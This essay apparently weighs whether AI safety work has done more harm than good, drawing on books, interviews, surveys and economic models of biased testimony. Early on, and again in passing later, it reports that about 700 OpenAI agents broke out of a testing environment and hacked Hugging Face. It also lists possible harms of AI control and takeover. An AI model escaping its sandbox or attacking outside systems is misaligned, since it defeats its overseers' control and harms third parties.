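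Gebru and Torres worked from published writing, so readers can check a good deal of the first step. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, though he thought other developments would overtake the problem. But an idea's origins don't show that it is false or that it caused anything. The second step needs evidence that transhumanist hopes, rather than money or scientific curiosity, motivated the people who founded and funded the labs. The founding of OpenAI and DeepMind provides some, but much of it concerns fear of AI rather than hope for utopia.

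The engineering argument is stronger and doesn't depend on eugenics. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A system built for one narrow task would have been much less likely to do that. Gebru's objection to large language models also isn't hindsight, since she co-wrote a well-known paper on their dangers in 2021, before ChatGPT.

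DAIR and the safety movement both depend on philanthropy and press attention. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in a paper critical of warnings about superintelligence, notes that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. Critics who focus on present-day harms could do a great deal with that money, but they would have to show that it would otherwise have gone to them, since Open Philanthropy might well have spent it on malaria nets. Torres has built much of a public career on criticising longtermism and would lose standing if longtermism turned out to be harmless.

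Since the paper, Gebru has continued to argue for small systems built for particular communities and tasks. Torres has increasingly written about what Torres calls pro-extinctionism, the belief that digital minds should replace biological humans. Williams makes the related charge that effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety, similarly warns in an essay in the same magazine as Williams's that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. Anyone can look up what a named person has written about this, but nobody seems to have counted how many people in the movement share the belief.

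Some campaigners who, unlike Gebru, fear extinction make a similar argument about the origins of the AI race. Connor Leahy of ControlAI blames the race on a culture rooted in transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism, according to a summary on CEOInterviews. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, which built open versions of models like GPT-3, and later ran an AI company. He has seen that culture from inside, but blaming it also makes his own part in the race look smaller.

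Political writers use a looser version that leaves out eugenics. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* says the philosophy comes close to giving the very rich moral permission to accumulate wealth and power. It grants that this is "in no way true" of everyone involved and that some effective altruists fund worthy projects. That concession makes its account of particular billionaires more credible, but it leaves little judgment of the movement as a whole.

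### What Hao and Mallaby found

Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby aren't asking anyone to join or fund a rival cause. Hao's *Empire of AI* is hostile to the industry and draws on interviews with dozens of current and former OpenAI employees. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a history of DeepMind centred on Demis Hassabis, who cooperated with the book. Hao and Mallaby both report that safety arguments helped drive the scaling of language models, and both quote the people who made those arguments.

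Amodei told Hao in 2019 that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so OpenAI looked for "things that aren't AGI" but that posed some of the same difficulties. Handling those well would make it readier for "the bigger leagues". Hao points out that this only makes sense if AGI is coming anyway. Building a risky model for practice may be worthwhile in that case, but otherwise the practice creates the danger. Geoffrey Irving told Mallaby that after his team at OpenAI had struggled to get models to follow instructions, they decided to "just make the language models stronger".

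Irving's remark is especially useful because he is plainly describing a decision he took part in. He has since joined the UK's AI Security Institute. In a post that *What Just Happened* quotes, he explains that safety work in labs also speeds up AI. He thinks the benefits often outweigh this, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". He confirms that people at the labs knew about the trade-off, though he doesn't say that he was wrong.

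Mallaby also writes that when Irving joined DeepMind, he knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't reveal this, but he told his new colleagues that they had better up their game. Irving was a safety researcher and he did spread the race from one company to another, but he did so by warning people that they were losing, so competition seems to have mattered at least as much as safety.

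Both authors go further than their evidence in places, and Ngo, who largely shares their view of what happened, corrects them. Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano supported the "aggressive scaling" of GPT-2, which he calls the "starting gun" for the race. Christiano told Ngo that he didn't support it, though readers have only his word for this and he has a reputation to protect. The evidence is much stronger for Amodei and Irving, who explained their reasons themselves. Placing the start of the race at OpenAI also suits Mallaby's book, which is about DeepMind's founder.

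Hao's overreach matters more to the verdict that safety work has done more harm than good. She writes that OpenAI's huge models and the race that followed "could only ever have arisen from the one place it actually did", because only OpenAI combined billionaire backing, its particular ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo replies that she doesn't take Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, seriously enough. As chips get cheaper, more people can afford to try the same thing. He also thinks she often tries to score points against the industry. Her interviews are excellent evidence of what people at OpenAI said and did, but she can't learn from them what Google or Facebook would have done by 2025 if OpenAI hadn't existed.

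### A bad company and a bad movement

In October 2026 the safety researcher Alex Turner said that OpenAI "has been very bad for the world overall", and that Anthropic should slow down more too. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that he had resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract. He never mentioned the safety movement as a cause, so anyone who quotes him against it must also argue that the movement caused OpenAI to exist and that the world would have been better off with whatever came instead.

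An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the second part. Suppose OpenAI has done 100 units of harm, and there is a 50% chance that it would never have started without the movement. The harm attributable to the movement is then 0.5 × (100 − the harm OpenAI's replacement would have done).

| What would have come instead of OpenAI | Harm it would have done | Harm to charge to the movement |
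|---|---|---|
| Nothing comparable | 0 | 50 |
| A slower company | 60 | 20 |
| Much the same company | 100 | 0 |
| A more reckless company | 140 | −20 |

A reader could accept everything Turner said and still choose any row, including the last, where the movement did good by helping to start a harmful company. Turner's remarks tend to support the lower rows. He asked how long it would take for another company that didn't want to slow down to come along if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, and suggested Meta, DeepSeek or Elon Musk's company. But he was talking about stopping now, when there are many competitors, so his remarks are weaker evidence about 2015. His years at DeepMind also gave him no special knowledge of OpenAI's founding.

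### Whether leaving would have made things worse

The defenders' main answer, in the bottom row of the table, is that somebody would have scaled up language models once chips were cheap enough. They argue that if everyone who worried about AI had refused to take part, people who didn't worry would have been in charge, and would have started with more computing power.

Ngo has a good reply for the case of ChatGPT. He suspects its makers reasoned that somebody else would launch such a product if they didn't. But the most likely people to do so were at DeepMind and Anthropic, where researchers who also called their work alignment were telling themselves the same thing. If they had all refused together, the excuse would have been false, at least for a while. The excuse is stronger when the competitor is Meta or a Chinese lab, which the movement had little hope of persuading.

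Defenders also say that one employee barely affects how fast AI develops, while a careful person in the right job might reduce the danger a good deal. That may be true of one employee, but if a thousand researchers each take a job for this reason, the companies gain a thousand researchers. Ngo therefore advises people to act as if they were choosing for many others in the same position. People who did so would be much less likely to join a lab they thought unethical in the hope of limiting the damage.

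People who give the defenders' answer often earn their living from it. CBS News says that Anthropic's listing made many of its employees millionaires and some of them billionaires. Carlsmith showed his explanation to Anthropic's communications staff before he published it. But he also wrote that technology like Anthropic's has a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species", which is surprising from a recruit with a stake in the company. In the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one participant thought that such warnings could persuade colleagues because they threatened the value of the speaker's shares. Outsiders were less likely to be persuaded, since many believe that talk of extinction is good for business.

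People who leave an AI company can lose some of their stake in it, but they don't all agree on what leaving achieves. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he moved to the evaluation group METR because he thinks competition pushes every leading company to neglect safety. He adds that Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck, which counts against the idea that careful owners make a lab safe. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation started the September argument, told an audience at Stanford, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," and said that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research.

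Coxon is famous for leaving, so he has a reason not to voice that doubt, which makes it better evidence of what he believes than his original thread. In the same conversation, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he admitted that he still held OpenAI shares and called them "blood money". By 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity.

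## What people in the field say when they are asked

Altman, Ngo, Elmore and Petti all chose to publish their views on the AI safety movement. Outspoken leavers are a poor sample of all leavers, and people who publish their opinions can be a poor sample of a whole field for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a field's 1,000 members think the movement has done more harm than good, and that half of them publish an opinion on it, compared with 5% of the rest. Readers then see 25 opinions from critics and about 48 from everyone else, so critics make up 5% of the field but write about 34% of the published opinions.

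Critics might well be keener to publish, because someone who thinks their colleagues are endangering the world has something urgent to say. But people with doubts may also keep quiet. If half the field thought safety work had done more harm than good, and those people were half as likely to publish as everyone else, they would supply about a third of the published opinions.

People in the field have reasons to keep quiet. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* mentions someone at a leading AI company who would have signed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, but feared for his career. This is a secondhand account of one anonymous person, and wanting to stop superintelligence is different from thinking that the safety movement did harm. Grants may also discourage criticism. Coefficient Giving's team that funds recruitment and training gave away more than $150 million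 in 2025, and anyone who hopes for some of that money has a reason to be tactful. Nobody knows whether fear of speaking out or eagerness to criticize has the larger effect, so critics could be overrepresented or underrepresented among published opinions.

### Seventeen interviews

One remedy is to ask people rather than wait for them to speak. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean, who worked in communications at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, chose interviewees for seniority, ease of access, and a range of opinions and backgrounds. All already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

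McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, how the safety community might prevent one, and which work would help most. McLean ended by asking whether the community had made any big mistakes.

| Mistake or complaint | Interviewees who raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract theory | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with outsiders | 6 |
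| The existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic is probably bad | 5 |
| Too much deference to a few leaders | 4 |
| Too close to the AI companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglect of the public and of government | 3 |

Only one complaint came from more than half of the interviewees, and some complaints contradicted each other. Four interviewees thought some people in the movement were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought people were too timid about saying that AI might take over. One interviewee favoured a pause. The counts are minimums, because McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone.

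Most of these mistakes would make the movement less useful without making it harmful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, said that most things people were doing were probably mistakes, but explained that they seemed about three times worse than they would be if people understood the situation better. Such work would still do good, only about a third as much as it could. The complaint about the three labs is more serious, but it is only one part of the movement's overall effect. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have been good overall, because ChatGPT got the world used to AI and made policymakers pay attention to it.

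McLean didn't ask whether the movement had done more good than harm, so we can't know from the interviews how many of the 17 doubted it. The clearest doubt came from Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, who said the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Gleave had little to gain from saying this about his own field, and his organisation published it. But someone could say "quite possibly" and still think the community probably did good.

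Elmore, Ngo and Alex Turner were also among the 17. McLean had looked for varied opinions, which tends to bring in more dissenters than a random sample would, so 5 out of 17 is not good evidence that 29% of the field holds the same view. The interviews do help in judging Ngo's motives. He told McLean that the movement was too inclined to seek power and that outsiders couldn't easily tell how far to trust its stated motives. He said this while still at OpenAI, years before he began a history meant partly to attract people to foundational research.

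The interviews record opinions from around the time GPT-4 was released, and McLean warned even then that some of those opinions might have changed before publication.

### What later surveys asked instead

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people in the field whether the movement has done more good than harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers how convincing AI experts find various routes to catastrophe. In February 2026, the organisers of a private gathering for leaders in existential risk surveyed those due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

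These estimates don't show whether the movement has done more harm than good. Two people could both put the risk at 25% even if one thinks the movement lowered it by ten percentage points and the other thinks the movement raised it by ten.

The gathering's survey also asked where more effort should go. Respondents leaned very slightly towards putting less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and 73% wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. Someone can want the field's priorities to change and still be proud of its past work. One respondent complained that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs", but added that this was fine.

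Other polls came closer. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (August 2025) asked whether to slow AI down and whether it was acceptable to take a safety job at an AI company. One respondent thought that a safety-minded person who joined a less careful lab would do net good. In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked forum users questions such as whether research on giving AI particular values is underrated. In July, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked whether work on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) was on track. One user answered that many current research directions could make some of those risks more likely.

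Another user, Vasco Grilo, didn't know how to answer the July polls because his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on what the terms meant. A poll on whether "AI safety" has been "net positive" would have the same problem unless it specified which parts of the movement to judge and what to compare them with.

### Karnofsky's nearly even odds

Some insiders have given probabilities. In 80,000 Hours' October 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin asked how confident someone could be that a well-defined safety project would do good. He suggested about 60/40 for work such as improving alignment or security, judged by how people will see it in 20 to 50 years, though he thought most such work would probably make no difference in the end. Karnofsky said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49."

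Karnofsky's 51/49 estimate was about one person choosing a project and judging it by its effects over billions of years, not the whole movement. He thought 60/40 was more reasonable for smaller goals. When Wiblin asked about doubling all the safety work in the world, Karnofsky agreed that doing far more of everything would probably have better odds than 51/49, because the noise shrinks as the number of projects grows.

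For example, suppose each project independently has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. The chance that their total effect is positive is about 73% for 1,000 projects and 98% for 10,000. But if the outcomes of any two projects have a correlation of only 0.01, the chance for 10,000 projects falls to about 58%.

AI safety projects probably aren't independent, since many share funders and assumptions. Four of McLean's interviewees complained that people deferred too much to a few leaders. If those leaders were wrong, many projects would fail together. The projects also differ in size, so helping to start one AI company might outweigh hundreds of research papers.

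Karnofsky works at Anthropic, so one would expect him to defend safety work confidently. That makes his doubt more believable than his remark in the same answer that AI safety is "a great cause to work in". But doubt can also be convenient, because it's hard to blame anyone for joining an AI company if nobody can tell whether a project will help or hurt.

### A list of possible harms

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) opens with Karnofsky's remark and then collects ways it could come true. Some of the harms are political. Bad rules could make things worse, campaigners could turn people against their cause, and almost any policy either concentrates control of AI, which raises the danger of tyranny, or spreads it, which raises the danger of misuse. In *Quotes*, a collection of similar worries, the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner says that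 a few companies are easier to coordinate and regulate, but that small groups with great power have usually been bad for everyone else.

Other harms on Schmied's list involve AI itself. Keeping AI under human control might let a cruel person take over the world, which could be worse than a takeover by AI. Strict control might also make AI systems hostile to people, or wrong the systems if their welfare matters. The list also includes safety-washing, a loss of integrity as the field grows, and faster AI development, including through the help the movement gave to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

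*Quotes* includes a subtler version of the last worry, from the writer Wei Dai. If company leaders and governments can see that a safety problem is unsolved, they will probably hold the AI back until it is solved. Solving it therefore brings release closer, which leaves less time for problems they can't see. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* added that tools for controlling AI could give attackers a new way in, as security software often has, because it needs deep access to the systems it protects.

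Most of these harms lie in the future, so no insider can report whether they will happen, though there is already a record of AI speeding up. Schmied doesn't think the movement has been net negative so far, and puts the chance that it has been net positive at "maybe 60%", which leaves up to 40% for net negative. But he says he has no properly considered view and that new evidence could easily change his mind, so the 60% is more useful as a sign of how unsure a well-informed insider can be than as a measurement.

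Schmied's probability also depends on his values. When Jamie Harris pointed out that safety work might delay the benefits of AI, Schmied answered that this isn't important to someone who cares mainly about the very long run. A patient waiting for a cure might give a different probability based on the same facts.

### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

The March 2026 argument over Asya Bergal's article, in which Habryka took part, was also about whether recruitment mostly supplies AI companies with staff. One participant defended the training programme MATS with made-up numbers. In this example, the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But the 500 extra capabilities researchers would still speed AI up, and the better ratio might not make up for the lost time.

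Someone who wrote of "our alumni", probably the MATS director Ryan Kidd, reported that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. He guessed that MATS would break even if it produced only one safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, though he thought one for every 10 "isn't crazy". If he is right, the actual ratio is 800 times what MATS needs to break even, or 80 times on the more cautious guess.

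The count deserves more trust than the guess. The count is less flattering to MATS than an earlier analysis that another participant quoted, in which 49% of alumni had jobs or internships in alignment or control and 1.4% in capabilities, a ratio of 35 to 1, though the two analyses may have defined the roles differently. The guess is more flattering than MATS's previous one. MATS had said that one more of its safety scholars was worth 5 to 10 more capabilities researchers, then raised the figure to 100, and it had measured neither.

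The conclusion depends almost entirely on that guess. Another participant suspected that much alignment work only makes today's models behave, which helps companies build stronger ones without solving the harder problems those will bring. Suppose that out of 90 alumni, 80 have safety jobs and 10 have capabilities jobs, and a critic reclassifies 60 of the safety jobs as capabilities work. The ratio becomes 20 to 70, which still passes easily if one safety researcher makes up for even 10 capabilities researchers. It fails if one makes up for only one or two, and no ratio passes if the typical safety researcher does net harm.

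### Who asks, and who answers

Bergal has a firmer opinion than Schmied or Karnofsky. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal guesses that groups working on global catastrophic risks have been "very positive on net", even counting the crimes of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Bergal's team funds much of this work, including MATS, so one would expect its members to believe roughly this.

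Bergal also asked several people outside the team for their views. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, said that some of this work had probably left the world in a much better position. He was answering Bergal's question, so eagerness to publish can't explain his opinion. But Bergal chose whom to ask, wanted support for an argument, and works for one of the field's largest funders, which few heads of research groups would want to offend.

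The February 2026 survey had a milder form of this problem. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, gave them memos promoting those ideas, and then polled them. One of the organisers agreed the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the commenter suggested.

A random sample would avoid bias in choosing whom to ask, and anonymity would remove much of the fear of losing a job or a grant. Pollsters would also need to find people who had left the field, since anyone who decided the work was harmful may no longer be on a staff list. None of this would remove people's motive to believe their own careers have been worthwhile. If an anonymous poll found that 75% of safety researchers thought the movement had done good, it would reliably measure their opinion, but nearly as many might think so even if the movement had done harm.

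## What agreement between opposed camps shows

Polls can't remove people's motives, but readers can look for claims that people with different interests all accept. David Sacks thinks the AI safety movement holds back the AI industry, and Holly Elmore thinks much of the movement helps the industry, but both think it does harm. That claim may seem more likely to be true because they agree on so little else.

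The table compares what five camps have said about six claims. A dash means the claim plays little part in the camp's case. The sorting is rough, and Oliver Habryka appears among the former insiders although he still runs LessWrong. Most cells are based on one or two people.

| Claim | Lab heads | Former insiders | Opponents of regulation | Campaigners for a halt | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
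| Safety people helped to found the labs | Yes (Altman) | Yes (Habryka, Ngo) | Partly: the two share a creed (Petti) | Yes | Yes, and some are glad |
| RLHF helped to sell chatbots | Yes (Hassabis) | Yes, a great deal (Habryka, Ngo) | – | – | Modestly (Christiano) |
| The movement sped AI up | Yes (Altman) | Yes (Habryka, Ngo) | – | Yes | A little (Christiano) |
| It slowed AI down | Amodei now hopes to | Hardly | Yes, or it soon will (Sacks) | Far too little | Somewhat, by keeping ideas quiet (Kulveit) |
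| It concentrated power | Closed models do (Zuckerberg) | It is too keen on power (Ngo) | Yes (Petti, Andreessen) | – | It might (Schmied) |
| It was net-negative | Altman meant praise | Unsure (Habryka) or won't say (Ngo) | Yes (Petti) | Yes, for those close to the labs (Elmore) | Probably not (Schmied) |

The camps agree most widely about the founding of the labs. Altman mentioned the movement's part in it as a compliment, Habryka mentioned it with regret, and some of Yudkowsky's defenders think it was worth losing a few years. These people want readers to draw opposite conclusions about the movement, so a shared motive can't easily explain why they describe the same events. The camps that discuss RLHF agree about the direction of its effect but disagree about its size. The camps agree much less about whether the movement sped AI up or slowed it down, which nobody could observe.

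### One verdict for contrary reasons

Sacks and Elmore seem to agree that AI safety work has done more harm than good, but their reasons conflict. Sacks complains that the movement slows AI down and Elmore complains that it helps companies race ahead, so at most one of these complaints can be right.

Their testimony can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who thinks faster AI is worse is 40% confident that the movement sped AI up on balance, and that Elmore's testimony multiplies the odds of this by 1.2. For this reader, Sacks's testimony that the movement slowed AI down is evidence in the movement's favour. If it is equally strong, it divides the odds by 1.2 and the reader stays at 40%. A reader who counted both as votes for "net-negative" would have multiplied the odds by 1.2 twice and gone up to 49%.

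Both critics could be partly right. The movement might have sped AI up before 2023 by helping to start companies and develop RLHF, then slowed it down by campaigning for rules. Or the two critics might mean different people. Elmore's campaign is part of the AI safety movement in the broad sense, and she presumably doesn't think it does harm.

This is plausible. Elmore and Sacks can both be right about the facts, but they can't both be right that the movement's total effect on timing was harmful. Suppose the movement brought powerful AI forward by 12 months in its early years and later delayed it by 6, so that AI arrives 6 months sooner overall. The movement then did harm on balance by Elmore's standard and good by Sacks's. If the later delay were 18 months instead, AI would arrive 6 months later, and both judgments would be reversed.

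Someone could still count both effects as harms, arguing that the movement helped start an AI race and then slowed the most careful developers while the others caught up. That argument is coherent and perhaps worrying. But neither Sacks's nor Elmore's testimony supports it, because each would welcome one of the two effects.

There is more real agreement about Anthropic. Sacks says the company uses fear to capture its regulators, and Elmore says effective altruists make it look safer than it is. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes Ngo, who lists trusting Anthropic too much among the movement's present mistakes. All three think people should believe less of what Anthropic says about safety. That is a much smaller claim than the verdict that safety work has done more harm than good, and readers can check part of it against the bill that Anthropic quietly circulated.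 Ngo also counts it as a mistake to try to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously, which many other critics of Anthropic would like to see.

### What a second report adds

When witnesses with opposite interests agree, a shared motive is an unlikely explanation, but they may still be relying on the same source. If Sacks and Elmore both repeated Altman's post about Yudkowsky, each for their own reasons, the claim would be no better supported than when Altman wrote it.

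Suppose a witness would report a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Two independent reports have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 = 9. Now suppose the second witness copies the first witness half the time and otherwise reports independently. Once the first witness has reported the claim, the chance that the second does too is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second report's ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, and the combined ratio falls to 4. If the second witness always copies, the second report has a ratio of 1 and the combined ratio is 3, the same as for the first report alone.

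| Reports | Combined ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 67% |
| Two, the second always copied | 3 | 67% |
| Two, the second copied half the time | 4 | 73% |
| Two, independent | 9 | 86% |
| Five, all but the first copied half the time | 9.5 | 86% |
| Five, independent | 243 | 99% |

So four half-copied reports add about as much as one independent report would.

A habitual copier who disagrees deserves more attention than one who agrees. The second witness in the example can fail to repeat the claim only when not copying, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if it is false. The ratio is 0.5, the same as for a fully independent witness. Ngo, for instance, largely accepts Karen Hao's and Sebastian Mallaby's histories of the labs, so his agreement with them adds fairly little, but readers should give his corrections as much weight as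 an independent witness's.

We can apply this to the founding story. The five retellings of Yudkowsky's role come from two sources, Altman's post and the anecdote about Peter Thiel, and Altman's line about DeepMind probably came from the anecdote. If we treat the sources as two reports with an even chance of copying, we should be 73% sure of Yudkowsky's role, compared with 99% if all five retellings were independent. The figure might be lower still, because Keach Hagey, who reports the introduction to Thiel, was writing Altman's biography and may have heard some of it from him.

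The broader claim, that safety people and their ideas helped to start the labs, is better supported because more of its evidence comes from separate sources. In *What Just Happened*, Ngo writes that the effect of alignment researchers on AI progress is apparent even to outsiders, and names Mallaby and Hao. The three accounts aren't independent, since Ngo draws on both books and all three authors rely on people who worked at the labs. But Hao quotes Dario Amodei and Mallaby quotes Geoffrey Irving, each explaining his own reasons, and neither explanation depends on Altman's post. Altman's 2015 blog and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI are separate evidence too.

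Fortune (2023) gives another reason for OpenAI's founding. It reports that the company's founders made it a nonprofit in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, because they feared that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. Fortune puts the price at $600 million and LittleSis puts it at more than $400 million, so the two probably didn't copy each other on that point. The founders could have feared both monopoly and extinction, so agreement that the movement helped doesn't show how much of the founding it explains.

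Readers are bad at discounting agreement that comes from a single source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. Another group read the same set, except that all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third read one article on each side. Compared with this third group, the group with four experts was 15 points more confident of improvement on a 100-point scale, and the group with one repeated expert was 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

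Participants had mostly noticed who the sources were. The effect also held when students rather than journalists had written the articles, so there was less reason to assume that the writers had checked anything. In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable than one repeated source. Even they didn't discount the repeated source by a statistically significant amount, although the difference was in that direction and the groups were small.

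People were much better at discounting repeated reports from one source in an experiment about whether a bear had come onto a school campus. Compared with a single report on each side, several reports that all relied on one student made readers only 4 points more confident, while reports that relied on several students who had seen the bear made them 23 points more confident. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for things that are hard to know. If so, readers should judge a claim about who introduced whom at a party fairly well. They are more likely to misjudge the claim that AI safety work has done more harm than good, which is more like a forecast for Japan's economy.

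### When opposed interests bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a reader can learn the truth from interested parties who can hide evidence but can't fake it. A sophisticated reader who knows what evidence exists and what each party wants may not need competition between them, because the reader assumes the worst about anything missing. The party with the best evidence therefore shows it, then the party with the next best has to show theirs to avoid looking worse, and so on. When the reader knows less, competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for it.

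*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the main condition for competing camps to bring out the truth, which is that somebody must want it known, whatever it is. That condition holds if the movement did great harm or great good. It may fail if the movement made little difference, because that finding would undercut both the critics' accusations and the defenders' claims of achievement. A few forum commenters have argued for that view anyway, but no camp has much reason to collect the evidence for it.

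Competition can even reduce how much competitors disclose. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, each of two drugs works for 20% of patients, and each company can tell patients whether its own drug will work for them. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only if a drug has more than a 50% chance of working. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither reveals anything. If each could also reveal whether the other's drug works, patients would learn the truth about both. AI companies and the movement's funders are in roughly the same position as companies that can reveal only facts about their own drug, since each holds the most telling records about itself. Giving outside evaluators access to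 the AI companies, as Amodei has proposed, would bring them closer to the case where others can reveal the truth about them.

Disclosure may also cost the witness money. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that adding a second witness can then leave the reader worse informed, even if the two want opposite things. Suppose a former employee has a document that helps their side a little, and publishing it means paying a lawyer. If nobody else will speak, silence looks suspicious and the fee may be worth paying. If someone else will speak, the employee expects the other witness's evidence to move readers towards the truth anyway, and so has less to gain by publishing. Both witnesses may reason this way and disclose less than they would have alone.

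The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs money, for example because a regulator might discover it and impose a fine. An additional witness then makes everyone disclose more. Critics of AI companies have often faced a cost for disclosing evidence, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when leaving OpenAI. Courts can force disclosure instead, and the evidence may not suit any camp. In an email released in *Musk v. Altman* and quoted by Willison, Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, "before Stability or someone else does". Opponents of regulation tend to treat open models as a way to spread power, but Altman thought releasing one would help keep newcomers from getting funded.

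Much of what people say about AI safety can't be verified. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" when they also cost nothing to send. Suppose the harm done by AI safety work is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A critic knows the number exactly and wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 higher. Readers can't trust an exact figure, because the critic would always exaggerate. In the standard model, the critic can credibly tell them only whether the harm is below or above 0.3. Readers then settle on the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the true figure is exactly 0.3, the critic wants readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the critic has no reason to lie about which side it falls on. If the critic wants to add 0.25 or more, no message is credible.

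Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, add a second expert to this model. The experts speak in turn, and everyone knows their biases. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both is better than consulting one, unless both are extremists, in which case the reader learns nothing. If they are biased in the same direction, the more biased expert adds nothing. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that experts with opposite biases may reveal everything they know if they can answer each other in a longer debate.

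This explains why agreement between Sacks and Elmore is such weak evidence. They are political opponents, but both want readers to accept a high estimate of the harm the movement did, so in the model's terms they have the same bias. The movement's defenders, who have the opposite bias, disagree with the verdict but agree that safety people helped to found the labs.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, is more optimistic about decisions that involve more than one question. Two experts can then reveal everything, however strong their biases, as long as those biases don't lie along one line. The reader listens to each expert on the combination of questions where that expert has no reason to mislead. Battaglini's 1999 draft uses the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act as an example. Environmentalists described the health effects and almost ignored jobs,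 the car industry did roughly the opposite, and Congress learned a good deal from hearing both. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simple version in a laboratory and confirmed that two senders gave more information than one, although how much depended on the details.

Readers can give some weight to what Demis Hassabis says about RLHF because he has no obvious stake in that dispute.

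In most of these models, the witnesses know the answer or have private evidence about it. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, witnesses start out knowing no more than the reader but can run tests that bear on the answer. Witnesses may have private evidence about particular events in AI safety, but nobody knows whether the work has done more harm than good, and no test would reveal it. Other conditions of the models also fail in this case.

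| Condition | Who helped to found the labs | Whether the movement did net harm |
|---|---|---|
| Some witnesses know the answer | Yes | No |
| Records can prove it | Partly | No |
| Somebody wants each possible answer known | Mostly | Not if the movement made little difference |
| Those who agree have opposite biases on this question | Yes | No |
| Readers know each witness's bias | Mostly | Mostly, apart from anonymous donors |

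Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out good evidence with useless messages. That assumption may not fully hold in the debate over AI safety, where thousands of tweets about "doomers" could do just that.

It may help to consult people with opposed interests one after another, in public. In many settings people can lie, but lying takes effort, as when a manager has to divert staff to fabricate data. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) concludes that in such settings this is the only arrangement that is efficient, simple and safe against collusion. Online comment threads come closer to it than most journalism does. Rohin Shah corrected Habryka about DeepMind's safety team in one thread, and commenters got Ngo to withdraw a claim about Amodei in another. Someone who read only the original posts would have missed both corrections.

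### Agreeing on a test in advance

Opponents can also design a test together, which researchers call adversarial collaboration. They agree beforehand on what they will measure and what each side predicts, which makes the result harder for either side to explain away.

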